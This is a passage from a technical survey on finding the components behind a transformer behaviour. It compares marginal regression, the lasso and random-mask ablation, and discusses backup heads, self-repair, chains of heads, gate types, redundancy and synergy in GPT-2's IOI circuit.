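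Genovese and colleagues also propose a rule for where to cut the ranking. Variables enter an ordinary regression in order of their scores, and the list ends at the last one whose addition moves the fitted values by at least σ√(2 log n). If the noisy condition holds, and the part of each relevant variable's contribution that the others cannot reproduce is large enough, this rule finds the exact set with probability approaching one. Circuit studies more often set k by hand or stop at a chosen level of circuit faithfulness, and neither choice has a comparable guarantee.

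### The lasso and its own condition

The best-known alternative, the lasso, fits all the variables together. It chooses the coefficients b that minimize

½‖y − Xb‖² + λ Σ<sub>j</sub>|b<sub>j</sub>|.

The second term penalizes the absolute size of every coefficient, which drives many of them to exactly zero. The variables with nonzero coefficients are the ones selected. Computing the full range of solutions takes on the order of p³ + np² operations, compared with np for marginal regression.

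A joint method might seem immune to correlations, but the lasso has a weakness of its own. Regress an irrelevant variable on all the relevant ones, and add up the resulting coefficients, reversing the sign of each one whose variable has a negative β. The irrepresentable condition requires this sum to lie between −1 and 1 for every irrelevant variable. In matrix form, with S for the relevant variables and N for the irrelevant ones,

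max |C<sub>NS</sub> C<sub>SS</sub><sup>−1</sup> sign(β<sub>S</sub>)| ≤ 1.

If the sum exceeds 1, one unit of the irrelevant variable can replace more than one unit of relevant variables, so using it lowers the total penalty. *The sparsity and bias of the Lasso selection in high-dimensional linear regression* (2008) shows that, without noise, the condition is necessary and sufficient for the lasso to select the right variables, and describes it as "somewhat restrictive".

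The lasso's condition depends only on the signs of the coefficients, while the marginal condition also depends on their sizes. For a given set of correlations, the lasso therefore succeeds for a wider range of coefficients. Two small examples, both with true coefficients (2, 1, 0) and no noise, show that neither condition implies the other.

| | Example 1 | Example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two relevant variables | −0.5 | −0.75 |
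| Correlations of the irrelevant variable with them | 0.4, 0 | 0, 0.4 |
| Marginal scores | 1.5, 0, 0.8 | 1.25, −0.5, 0.4 |
| Top two by marginal score | First and third (wrong) | First and second (right) |
| Irrepresentable sum | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Lasso coefficients at λ = 0.1 | 1.8, 0.8, 0 | 1.54, 0.51, 0.09 |

In the first example, the second variable's score is 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0. The irrelevant third variable scores 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 because it is correlated with the first, so marginal ranking places it above the second, which matters. The lasso selects the right pair, though its coefficients are slightly too small. Regressing the third variable on the other two gives coefficients of 0.53 and 0.27, which sum to 0.8, so including it would not improve the fit enough to offset the lasso penalty.

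In the second example, the second variable's score is 1 − 0.75 × 2 = −0.5. The sign is wrong, and a researcher who relied on it would conclude that the second variable lowers the response. But the score's absolute value still exceeds the irrelevant third variable's 0.4, so ranking by absolute value finds the right set. No value of λ makes the lasso select exactly the right pair, because one unit of the third variable replaces 0.69 units of the first and 0.91 of the second.

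The two failures have different consequences for screening. At λ = 0.1, the lasso in Example 2 keeps both relevant variables and adds an irrelevant one, which a later test could remove. Marginal ranking in Example 1 drops a relevant variable, and later tests of the shortlist can't recover it. *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (2008) shows that even when the irrepresentable condition fails and the lasso selects the wrong set, the estimated coefficients can converge to the true ones.

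Strong correlation among the relevant variables hurts the lasso because the inverse matrix C<sub>SS</sub><sup>−1</sup> becomes very large when those variables nearly determine one another. Marginal regression doesn't invert a matrix, and Genovese and colleagues count its tolerance of collinearity as an advantage. Kazemitabar and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because they require success for all coefficients in a class at once, not just for one particular set. By that standard, near-collinearity among the relevant variables also defeats marginal regression. A researcher who doesn't know the coefficients in advance should probably use the stricter standard.

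If observations outnumber variables and no variable is an exact combination of others, ordinary regression avoids both problems, at least when there is no noise, because C<sup>−1</sup>α = β. This is realistic for the heads of a small model, because a researcher can generate as many runs as needed.

### Regressing outputs on observed activations

How these results apply to a network depends on what X represents. One option is to use measurements observed while running the model on many prompts. For each prompt, a researcher can record a number for each component, such as how far its output pushes the residual stream toward the correct answer. The researcher can then correlate each component's numbers with the logit difference.

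The correlations between components then come from the prompts and the model, outside the researcher's control. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads both respond to a repeated name, so their activity should be correlated across a set of prompts where only some repeat a name. All of the problems with Cβ apply. A component that contributes nothing can score high because it responds to the same feature of the prompt as a component that does contribute.

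A relevant component can also disappear. Bühlmann, Kalisch and Maathuis (2009), in *Variable selection in high-dimensional linear models*, give an example that fits a transformer well:

X<sub>1</sub> = ε<sub>1</sub>, X<sub>2</sub> = X<sub>1</sub> + ε<sub>2</sub>, y = X<sub>1</sub> − X<sub>2</sub> + ε.

X<sub>1</sub> can be read as an early component and X<sub>2</sub> as a later one that copies X<sub>1</sub> and subtracts the copy from the output. Substituting for X<sub>2</sub> gives y = −ε<sub>2</sub> + ε, so X<sub>1</sub> is uncorrelated with y even though its coefficient is 1. A hidden variable can produce the same pattern of correlations. In a network, that variable could be anything missing from the candidate list, such as the MLP layers in a study of attention heads.

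Including every component in one regression would fix the arithmetic but would still not measure the effect of an intervention. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) scores each attention head by its direct contribution to the difference between two answers, and sums these scores over sets of heads. The sums may not equal the effect of an intervention, because the final normalization and the interactions between a head and later layers can be nonlinear, so the paper tests selected sets separately by replacing the outputs of all their heads in a single run.

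### Random masks remove the correlations

The alternative is to use the interventions themselves as the regression variables. For a fixed prompt, m<sub>j</sub> is 1 if component j computes normally and 0 if the researcher replaces its activation. The researcher sets each m<sub>j</sub> to 1 independently with probability q, runs the model with the resulting mask m, and records the score v(m). After many runs, the researcher regresses v on m.

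The mask entries are independent, so their covariance matrix is q(1 − q) times the identity matrix. The two kinds of coefficient are then the same:

joint coefficient of j = cov(m<sub>j</sub>, v) / (q(1 − q)) = marginal coefficient of j.

Both equal the average score with component j in place minus the average score with it replaced, which is the average effect over random subsets from the previous section. This holds for any v, however the network's components interact, because the calculation assumes only that the coin flips are independent.

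If the components' contributions on a prompt add, with sizes 2, 1 and 0, random masks give scores of 2, 1 and 0 in both worked examples. Correlations between the components' activity across prompts do not affect these scores. The irrepresentable condition also holds, because independent switches are uncorrelated.

Shah and colleagues used almost this design. They call their method COAR, for component attribution via regression. It replaces a fixed fraction of the components in each run, chosen at random, which makes the switches very slightly dependent: if one component is out, the others are a little more likely to be in. With N components, every pair of switches has a correlation of −1/(N − 1), or −0.007 for 144 heads. For additive contributions, putting this into Cβ gives

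α<sub>j</sub> = N/(N − 1) × (β<sub>j</sub> − average β).

The signed ranking is therefore unchanged. The scores all shift by the same small amount.

With finitely many runs, some correlation remains by chance, and the effects of all the other components add noise to each marginal score. If half the components are removed in each of M runs, the standard error of a marginal score is about 2/√M times the standard deviation of v, or 6% of it for 1,000 runs. With only 5% removed, the factor rises to 4.6/√M because each component is missing from so few runs. Fitting the components jointly removes the part of this noise that a linear model can explain. So with random masks, joint regression improves precision but does not correct a bias.

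Fitting the scores can take many runs. For each image they analyzed, Shah and colleagues used 50,000 runs on a classifier with 2,306 components, 100,000 on one with 22,720, and 200,000 on one with 82,944. The scores generalized to somewhat larger ablations than those used for fitting. On the smallest classifier, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs fell from 0.74 to 0.68 when the share of ablated components rose from 10% to 15%.

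### What interactions can still hide

When masks are independent, a relevant component scores zero only if its positive effects in some contexts exactly cancel its negative effects in others. XOR with a fair coin is the simplest case. If a component's effect never changes sign, nothing cancels, so its average effect is zero only if the component has no effect in any context. This holds for any q strictly between 0 and 1, and it applies to AND, OR and the two-out-of-three rule.

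A nonzero average may still be too small to detect, for example when many components can substitute for one another. Real networks can also violate the same-sign assumption, as the heads outside the IOI circuit do when treated as one group.

The usual experiment removes one component at a time from the intact model, which tests only a tiny part of the space of possible masks. Each mask is a corner of a cube with one dimension per component. The intact model is one corner, and each single removal moves along one edge from it. If contributions add, removing a component has the same effect along every edge in its direction, so p + 1 runs recover every coefficient exactly and random masks would waste compute. If contributions don't add, the effect of removing a component from the intact model may not represent its effect when other components are already removed.

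For example, the cube for the two-out-of-three rule has 12 edges. The score doesn't change along the three edges at the intact corner or the three at the empty corner, but it changes by 1 along each of the other six. Removal and restoration measure only the edges at those two corners, so both give every component a score of 0, while averaging over random masks gives each component 0.5.

Removing components one at a time recovers the whole set of relevant components when their contributions are additive, or more generally when removing each one has a visible effect with all the others in place. Random masks work under a weaker condition, because each relevant component only needs a visible effect on average across masks. However, they require many more runs, and the resulting scores partly reflect how heavily damaged models behave.

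### Which conditions a researcher can check

Some of these conditions depend only on the variables, so a researcher can compute them before looking at the response. Others depend on the unknown answer.

| Condition | Can a researcher check it? |
|---|---|
| All correlations between candidates are small | Yes, from the data on the candidates alone |
| The switches are independent | Yes, the experimenter sets them |
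| Irrepresentable condition | Only for a proposed relevant set with proposed signs |
| Every relevant score exceeds every irrelevant one | Only with the true set and coefficients |
| Nonzero coefficients are large enough | No, except through knowledge from outside the data |
| Contributions are additive | Partly, by predicting the results of new masks |
| No relevant variable cancels out | Only in part, by adjusting for or removing other variables |

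Without noise, the lasso finds the exact set of relevant variables whenever their number is below (1 + μ)/(2μ), where μ is the largest correlation between any two variables. With μ = 0.05, that allows up to ten relevant variables. Marginal regression has a similar guarantee if the nonzero coefficients are also of comparable size. Genovese and colleagues consider such bounds very conservative, because the bounds have to hold in the worst case. But they say that checking the exact marginal condition is almost as hard as finding the relevant set.

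Checking the scores' predictions on new masks tests additivity directly. Shah and colleagues reached a correlation of 0.65 on the mid-sized classifier, which means that a linear model explained roughly 40% of the variation. The network adds no randomness on a fixed image, so the rest must come from interactions or from errors in estimating the scores. Shah and colleagues stress that additive scores predict this well even though the model is clearly not linear. For finding a complete set of components, the unexplained 60% matters more, because it could include the effect of a component that acts mainly through interactions.

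### The dispute over assuming no cancellation

The no-cancellation condition is the assumption researchers most often make without testing. Bühlmann and colleagues give a precise version, called partial faithfulness: if a variable has zero correlation with y after adjusting for some set of other variables, its coefficient is zero. The set may be empty, so a relevant variable must have a nonzero marginal correlation with y. If this assumption holds and the true correlations are known, discarding every variable with zero marginal correlation never removes a relevant one.

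They also prove that partial faithfulness is a mild assumption in one sense. It holds with probability one if no variable is an exact linear combination of the others and the nonzero coefficients are drawn at random from any continuous distribution. A cancellation requires the coefficients to satisfy an exact equation such as β<sub>2</sub> = −rβ<sub>1</sub>, and coefficients drawn this way do so with probability zero.

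One objection is that finite data can't distinguish an exact zero from a small number. *Uniform consistency in causal inference* (Robins, Scheines and colleagues, 2003) proved that for every sample size, there are pairs of distributions that correspond to different causal effects but can't be told apart using the data. So no method can guarantee a fixed error rate at a fixed sample size in every case the assumption allows. Near-zero scores also become more likely as the number of relevant components grows. If 26 relevant scores were independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, there would be a 74% chance that at least one fell within 0.05 of zero.

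In *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013) measured how common near-cancellation is in random linear causal networks with ten variables, each directly connected to two others on average. They drew connection strengths uniformly from −1 to 1. In about 90% of the networks, at least one relationship that should have been visible had a correlation below 0.01. This figure overstates the problem for screening, because it covers every pair of variables after adjusting for every possible set of others, while screening uses only one correlation per candidate.

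Their explanation is more relevant to transformers. Strong connections mostly keep effects from nearly canceling when few paths connect two variables, but effects along many paths can cancel even if every connection is strong. In a transformer, the residual stream gives each component a direct path to the output and many indirect paths through later layers.

Defenders of the assumption have responded by weakening it. Spirtes and Zhang (2014), in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, regain control over errors with a less demanding condition. Uhler and colleagues note a drawback, which is that the method sometimes returns "undecidable". *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference* argues that procedures modified to work under a weaker condition are also more robust when the standard one holds. The equivalent for a list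 of components would be a third category for candidates that the experiment could neither include nor rule out.

A different objection is that real systems are not random draws. *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters* argues that evolved systems are highly likely to violate faithfulness because they contain mechanisms that keep some quantity at an equilibrium. If a body holds its temperature steady, the temperature barely correlates with the things that would otherwise change it. Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, agrees that the usual defenses do not cover such systems and expects these systems to be widespread, but does not think they rule out causal inference.

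Training also involves selection, so the argument from random coefficients only weakly supports assuming no cancellation in a network. With interventions, researchers can rely on a weaker assumption. Suppose that component A directly raises the score by 1, and that a later component B responds to A by lowering the score by 1. Removing A from the intact model has no net effect, because B's response disappears too. Random masks disable B in some runs, where A's contribution of 1 becomes visible. If B is disabled half the time, A's average effect is 0.5.

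## Backup components and components that depend on each other

A removal effect near zero can mean that a component does nothing, that its positive and negative effects cancel, or that another component does the same job once the first is gone. When components work in sequence, each one's removal effect includes the same loss, so adding the effects overstates their joint importance. The IOI circuit contains both backup components and components that work in sequence.

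### How a backup hides two components

Suppose a primary component normally writes the answer, and a backup can write it if the primary does not. This is the OR rule. Removing either component alone changes little, so a list of components chosen by their individual removal effects can leave out both.

Gong and colleagues studied the three name movers and eight backup name movers of GPT-2 small. They set the outputs of chosen heads to zero and measured how far the logit difference fell from 2.57, its value in the intact model.

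| Heads removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The joint effect of the 11 name movers and backups was almost twice the sum of their individual effects, whereas the joint effect of random sets of 11 heads was close to the sum.

If we treat each group as a single component, the interaction is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. Removing the backups has an effect of 0.30 in the intact model and 1.02 once the name movers are gone. Removing the name movers has an effect of 0.28 with the backups in place and 1.00 without them. The interaction is the same whichever group is removed first, so a backup and its primary each reduce the other's measured effect by the same amount, here 0.72.

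The table also shows that comparing a joint effect with the sum of the single effects reveals a backup only if the backup is already in the set being tested. A researcher who compared the two for the three name movers alone would get 0.28 and 0.30, and would see no sign of a large interaction.

Some parts of the circuit have no such replacement. Zeroing the four S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the wrong name, lowered the logit difference by 1.31, more than four times the drop from zeroing the name movers themselves.

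### Self-repair and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues found the backups in 2022 by removing the name movers and looking for heads that then affected the output directly. McGrath and colleagues (2023) named this kind of compensation the Hydra effect. The more general term is self-repair, which means that after a researcher removes a component, later components change their behavior and partly make up for the loss.

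The early evidence for self-repair came from narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads while models processed text from the full training distribution. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes. On average, it restored only part of the removed head's direct effect on the output, but the amount varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the original effect. In those cases, removing a helpful head improved the score, so a small average removal effect can be the average of large losses on some prompts and gains on others.

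Rushing and Nanda identify two mechanisms. One is the final LayerNorm, which centers the residual stream and divides it by its standard deviation before the model computes its logits. If removing a head lowers the standard deviation, the division makes the contributions of the remaining components larger. For example, suppose all components together raise the logit difference by 10, and one head supplies 3 of that. Removing the head leaves 7. If the standard deviation also falls by 5%, the result is 7/0.95, or about 7.4, so the measured loss is 2.6 instead of 3, even if no other component changes its output. If the head's output had partly canceled the rest of the stream, removing it would increase the standard deviation and make the loss larger than 3.

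The other mechanism is anti-erasure. In the intact model, small sets of MLP neurons cancel part of what a head writes. When the head is removed, they cancel less, which offsets some of the loss.

Neither mechanism explains why a network would repair damage that it never encountered in training. Rushing and Nanda discuss one possible reason, in a part of their work that they describe as speculative. Under the iterative inference hypothesis, each layer slightly improves the current prediction, whatever state the residual stream is in. If an earlier contribution is missing, later layers have more left to correct. Self-repair would then be a side effect of how layers normally work, and no component would need to be a dedicated backup.

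LayerNorm explains only a small part of the backup effect in the IOI circuit. Gong and colleagues recorded the normalization denominators in the intact run and reused them after removing the name movers. They measured how much removing each head changed the model's whole output distribution, and how much that effect grew when the name movers were gone. With the denominators fixed, the eight backups kept 81% of their growth. The average growth of the other heads fell from about zero to below zero, so rescaling had also made unrelated heads look slightly more like backups.

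Heads other than the eight backups also respond. Gong and colleagues measured each head's direct contribution to the logit difference by projecting its output onto the direction that separates the two names.

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backup name movers | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.17 |

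The other heads compensate for slightly more of the loss than the backups do. Some of their change probably comes from the negative name movers, which write against the answer less once the name movers are removed. A list of backups that includes only heads resembling the name movers would miss about half of the compensation.

Gong and colleagues also blocked the backups' response, because direct contributions do not prove that it matters. When they removed the name movers and held the eight backups at their outputs from the intact run, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. The response also grew gradually as they removed more name movers. The average effect of removing a single backup was 0.046 with all three name movers intact, and it rose to 0.059, 0.083 and 0.102 with one, two and three removed. The effect of removing a random head stayed between about 0.01 and 0.02.

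### A dormant backup can look like an irrelevant head

Gong and colleagues prove that a large class of scores for single components cannot always find backups without removing other components. They construct a model in which a backup b and an irrelevant component n look identical until the primary component is removed.

Let q be 1 when the primary is in place and 0 when it is removed. Let a<sub>b</sub> and a<sub>n</sub> be the activations of b and n, both equal to 1 in the intact model and 0 after removal. The model's logits are

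z = z<sub>base</sub> + [q + (1 − q)a<sub>b</sub>] w,

where w is a change in the logits, such as a push toward the right answer, and z<sub>base</sub> is everything else. The activation a<sub>n</sub> doesn't appear because n has no effect.

In the intact model q = 1, so the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of a<sub>b</sub>. The two components then match on three measurements:

- Both activations are 1.
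- Both removal effects are zero.
- Both derivatives are zero, since ∂z/∂a<sub>b</sub> = (1 − q)w = 0 and z does not depend on a<sub>n</sub>.

Any score computed from these three measurements must be the same for b and n. Once the primary is removed, q = 0 and the bracket equals a<sub>b</sub>. Removing b then takes away w, while removing n still changes nothing.

More prompts or more accurate gradients would not help, because the two components have exactly the same measurements. The result applies to single removal effects and to scores that multiply an activation by a local gradient, but not to restoration effects, which are measured in a run where the primary's contribution is already missing. Restoring b in that run brings back w.

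It also does not cover every measurement on an intact model. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely their output size tracked that of the name movers across prompts. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 93% of the time. This figure was 96% when heads were ranked by their attention to the indirect object's name, and 60% when they were ranked by the effect of removing each head alone. However, the attention ranking requires knowing what name movers do, and a head can be active at the same time as the name movers without being able to replace them.

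Real backups are also less dormant than the one in the proof. In the intact model, backup head 10.6 already gives 29% of its attention to the indirect object's name, and its direct contribution is 0.07, which rises to 0.21 after the name movers are removed. The proof therefore shows that single-component scores can miss a backup, but it doesn't show that they miss every one.

### Which heads replace the name movers?

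Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four natural candidates, the backups that most resemble name movers (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10), have about the same removal effect whether or not the name movers are in place. They measured each backup's interaction with the group of three name movers. Adding this interaction to the backup's removal effect in the intact model gives its removal effect after the group is removed.

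| Backup head | Resembles a name mover | Effect in intact model | Effect without name movers | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Yes | 0.11 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| 10.1 | Yes | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 9.0 | Yes | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| 10.6 | Yes | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| 9.7 | No | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| 11.9 | No | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 10.2 | No | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| 11.2 | No | −0.36 | 0.24 | 0.60 |

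This seems to conflict with the strong backup effect that Gong and colleagues report, but the two studies differ in what they removed and how.

One difference is that Gong and colleagues removed all eight backups, including 10.2 and 11.2, which have the largest interactions in the table. The eight interactions sum to 1.06, and 11.2 alone accounts for more than half of that total. Head 11.2 hurts performance in the intact model and helps only when the name movers are gone. A strong group effect is therefore compatible with three heads being nearly unchanged. Removing the backups together also captures interactions among them. In the zero-ablation experiment, after the name movers were gone, the effects of removing each of the eight backups alone sum to about 0.82, while removing all eight together has an effect of 1.02.

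The two studies also used different replacements. Zeroing a name mover stops it from writing anything. Vaidyanathan and colleagues inserted its activation from a prompt with three unrelated names, so later layers still received output typical of a name mover, but with information about the wrong names. Heads that respond to a missing output may react more strongly to zeroing. Neither study repeated its measurements with the other's replacement, so the size of any difference is unknown.

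Replacing activations with zeros is unlikely to explain all of the backup behavior. Gong and colleagues found that the eight backups stood out at least as clearly when the replacements were averages, activations from other IOI prompts or random values. But they measured changes in the whole output distribution, which may not match changes in the logit difference.

Another explanation is that the original definition of a backup doesn't require a head's effect to increase when other heads are removed. Wang and colleagues removed the name movers and then chose heads whose direct effect exceeded a 2% threshold, a criterion that Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe in their comparison of the eight heads. A head that contributes equally before and after the removal can meet this criterion. The evidence that the group as a whole compensates is therefore stronger than the evidence that each member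 is a backup.

A gap between a head's restoration and removal effects can show that the head has a substitute, but identifying the substitute requires removing candidates together. Head 10.10 has a restoration effect of 0.48 and a removal effect of only 0.11, which suggests that something else in the intact model can do its work. Its interaction with the name movers is almost zero, so that group is not the substitute.

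### Chains make single effects add up to too much

Now suppose component A passes a signal to component B, which uses it to produce the answer. As with the AND rule, removing either component eliminates the answer, and removing both has no larger effect. In a chain of five such components, the effects of removing each one alone would sum to five times the effect of removing them all together.

The IOI circuit has such chains between the early heads that detect the repeated name (previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads) and the S-inhibition heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction for all 36 pairs of one early head and one S-inhibition head, and every interaction was negative.

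The strongest interaction, −0.50, is between induction head 5.5 and S-inhibition head 8.6. Removing 5.5 alone lowers performance by 1.08, and removing 8.6 alone lowers it by 1.21. Removing both lowers it by 1.79, less than the sum of 2.29. Once 8.6 is gone, removing 5.5 lowers performance by only 0.58, about half its original effect. The remaining effect shows that 5.5 also influences the output by routes that don't pass through 8.6.

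These two heads have the largest removal effects in the model, partly because both effects count the loss of the same signal. This double counting is fine for finding which heads the intact model depends on, but it makes it a mistake to read the effects as shares of the behavior. It also helps explain why a removal ranking can place many members of one chain above a name mover that has a substitute.

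Chains and backups can also offset each other in a total. The total of −0.91 for the 26 heads of the IOI circuit adds negative interactions, such as those in chains, to positive ones, such as those between name movers and backups.

The early MLPs in the year-span task show both relationships. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), who first described the task's circuit, presented these MLPs as a chain in which each relies on the ones before it, except that MLP 2 does not rely on MLP 1. A pure chain would have only negative interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested every pair among the first four MLPs, replacing their outputs with either the average output over prompts whose start year ends in 01 or the output on a matched prompt of that kind.

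| Pair | Interaction with average output | Interaction with matched output |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 0 and MLP 1 | −0.286 | −0.282 |
| MLP 0 and MLP 2 | −0.391 | −0.429 |
| MLP 0 and MLP 3 | −0.361 | −0.394 |
| MLP 1 and MLP 2 | +0.216 | +0.194 |
| MLP 1 and MLP 3 | −0.039 | −0.057 |
| MLP 2 and MLP 3 | +0.134 | +0.087 |

MLP 2 has a positive interaction with both MLP 1 and MLP 3, so it can partly replace each of them. This is why removing MLP 1 and MLP 2 separately causes damage of 0.374 and 0.517, but removing them together causes 1.107, more than the sum. MLP 2 also depends on MLP 0. "Backup" therefore describes a relationship between components, since one component can back up another while depending on a third. The interactions have the same signs with both ablation replacements, so the signs are less likely to come from the choice of ablation.

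### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same distinctions to connections. It sorts the edges that enter a component, the receiver, into three types of gate. In an AND gate every input is necessary, in an OR gate any one input is enough, and in an ADDER gate each input contributes independently.

In a toy model, two heads and a receiver are enough to produce AND, OR and ADDER gates. The heads write numbers into the residual stream, and the receiver computes a function of their sum x. If each head writes 1 when active, the function max(0, x − 1) gives an AND gate, because the output is 1 only when both heads are active. The function 1 − max(0, 1 − x) gives an OR gate, because the output is 1 when at least one head is active. For the ADDER gate, the heads write 1 and 1.5 and the function is max(0, x), so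 each active head adds its own amount to the output.

Removal detects AND and ADDER edges, while restoration detects OR and ADDER edges. Chen and colleagues therefore search for one circuit with each kind of experiment and compare the results:

- Edges only in the removal circuit are AND edges.
- Edges only in the restoration circuit are OR edges.
- Edges in both circuits are ADDER edges.

One method for finding a single complete circuit scores each edge by the sum of its effects in the two directions. This roughly doubles the computation but avoids testing every combination of edges.

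This account also explains why some searches return different circuits on different runs. These searches test edges in turn and permanently remove any that seem unimportant. At an OR gate with two inputs, removing the first edge changes nothing, so the search discards it. The other edge is then essential, so the search keeps it, and which edge survives depends on the order of testing. A gradient score can miss both edges because it leaves all other edges in place.

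This loss has little effect on a circuit's faithfulness, because one edge of an OR gate is enough to produce the gate's full output. Chen and colleagues tested three search methods on three tasks, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Adding restoration effects made little difference to faithfulness overall, although it helped the gradient method. But removing circuits found using both removal and restoration effects hurt task performance more than removing circuits of the same size found using removal effects alone.

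They also checked whether the edge types behave as their names suggest by removing one or two edges of the same type from the same receiver on the IOI task. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one OR edge did little damage. Removing two ADDER edges did clearly more damage than removing one. When they matched the edges to the known IOI heads, each type tended to have its own role.

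| Gate | Where the inputs usually come from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Heads with different functions | Duplicate-token and previous-token heads feeding an induction head |
| OR | Heads with the same function | Several induction heads feeding an S-inhibition head |
| ADDER | Early and late layers, often including MLPs | Three name movers feeding the output |

When Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers, the effects were nearly additive, which fits the ADDER example. ADDER gates also had the largest effects on the output, while AND and OR gates had similar, smaller effects.

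The share of each type depends heavily on the search method. The method that tests edges in turn found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges. The gradient method found fewer OR edges, and a method that learns which edges to keep found few AND or OR edges. Chen and colleagues attribute this to ranking by the effect of single edges, since an AND gate with two inputs divides its effect between them. The labels also depend on circuit size. If the removal circuit is much larger than the restoration circuit, many ADDER edges appear only in the removal circuit and look like AND edges. Chen and colleagues limit this by comparing circuits with equal numbers of edges. Because the reported shares partly reflect the search, they do not show how common each gate is in language models.

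Three gates also cannot describe every interaction, although Chen and colleagues say that combinations of them can represent any circuit. The comparison would label the two inputs of an XOR rule as ADDER edges, even though removing both has no effect. It would miss all three inputs of the two-out-of-three rule.

### Redundancy and synergy

A component can be replaceable in one context and essential in another, which a single label or average can hide. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, therefore give each component three numbers. They start from the gain in the score from adding component i to a set C of other components:

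g<sub>i</sub>(C) = v(C with i) − v(C).

They calculate this gain for every possible C and then define

- uniqueness U = the smallest gain
- redundancy R = the gain with no other component in place − the smallest gain
- synergy S = the largest gain − the gain with no other component in place.

U, R and S add up to the largest gain from adding the component. Under OR, adding a component gains 1 when the other is absent and 0 when it is present, so U = 0, R = 1 and S = 0. Under AND, adding it gains 0 when the other is absent and 1 when it is present, so U = 0, R = 0 and S = 1. The decomposition therefore distinguishes OR from AND, even though a component's average gain over random subsets is the same under both.

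Aghilar and colleagues also show why pair scores may not be enough. Suppose the correct answer is 1 when an odd number of three random bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Replacing one or more bits with random values makes the prediction wrong half the time, so the expected squared error stays at 0.5 until all three bits are available, when it falls to 0. Several standard interaction scores are zero for every pair because the effect depends on all three bits together. The decomposition gives each bit a synergy of 0.5.

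For the IOI task, they selected ten heads and tested all 1,024 subsets, replacing the heads left out with average activations. For each pair of heads, and every combination of the other eight, they compared the gain from adding both with the sum of the gains from adding each one alone. A pair's synergy is the largest amount by which the joint gain exceeded that sum, and its redundancy is the largest amount by which it fell short.

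| Roles of the two heads | Mean synergy | Mean redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Induction and previous-token | 0.282 | 0.000 |
| Two name movers | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Duplicate-token and S-inhibition | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 0.000 | 0.226 |

These results fit the rest of the evidence on the circuit. Induction and S-inhibition heads form a chain, so they have high synergy and almost no redundancy. Duplicate-token and induction heads provide the same signal by different routes, so they are redundant. The results are less clear for pairs of heads with the same role. The paper's summary calls them mainly redundant, but its averages show more synergy than redundancy for both name movers and S-inhibition heads.

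The experiment provides little evidence about the best-known redundancy in the circuit, because none of the ten heads is a backup name mover. The pair scores are extremes over 256 contexts, so one unusual context can determine a score, and measurement error tends to raise both synergy and redundancy. Aghilar and colleagues also equate a head's gain when no other heads are in place with its ordinary single-ablation score. Their formula defines a different quantity, because an ordinary ablation removes the head while all the others remain.

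### Redundancy can have either sign

Papers also disagree on which sign of an interaction means redundancy. Gong and colleagues compare losses from removal, so redundant components have a positive interaction. Aghilar and colleagues start with components absent and count the gains from adding them. For two components in the same context, their quantity is

v({A,B}) − v({A}) − v({B}) + v(∅) = −I(A,B),

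where I(A,B) is the interaction of the removal effects. Redundant components therefore have a negative value.

| Quantity | Both components needed (AND) | Either component enough (OR) |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction of losses from removal | Negative | Positive |
| Interaction of gains from addition | Positive | Negative |
| Mediated interaction, INT | Positive | Negative |

Sign conventions can differ even within a paper. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use INT for a component and the rest of the model, and the interaction of losses for pairs and groups. Backup head 10.2 has an INT of −0.07 and an interaction of +0.26 with the name movers, and both values indicate redundancy despite their opposite signs. A reader can find a formula's convention by applying the formula to the OR rule, where v is 0 when both components are absent and 1 otherwise. The result has the sign that the formula gives to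 redundancy.

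## Components that oppose each other and effects that cancel

A backup component hides another component's importance by doing the same job. A component can also look unimportant because another component opposes it, or because its own effects nearly cancel across different prompts or paths. Both happen in real networks, and either can make an importance ranking misleading even when every measurement is exact.

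### Suppressor variables

Statisticians call a predictor a suppressor variable if it has little or no association with the response on its own but improves the fit of a model that also contains other predictors. In an example from *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), the suppressor helps by removing noise that it shares with another variable. A minimal version uses a signal s and independent noise d, each with variance 1:

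X<sub>1</sub> = s + d, X<sub>2</sub> = d, y = s.

X<sub>2</sub> is uncorrelated with y, and X<sub>1</sub> alone explains only half of y's variance. But X<sub>1</sub> − X<sub>2</sub> = s, so the two together predict y perfectly.

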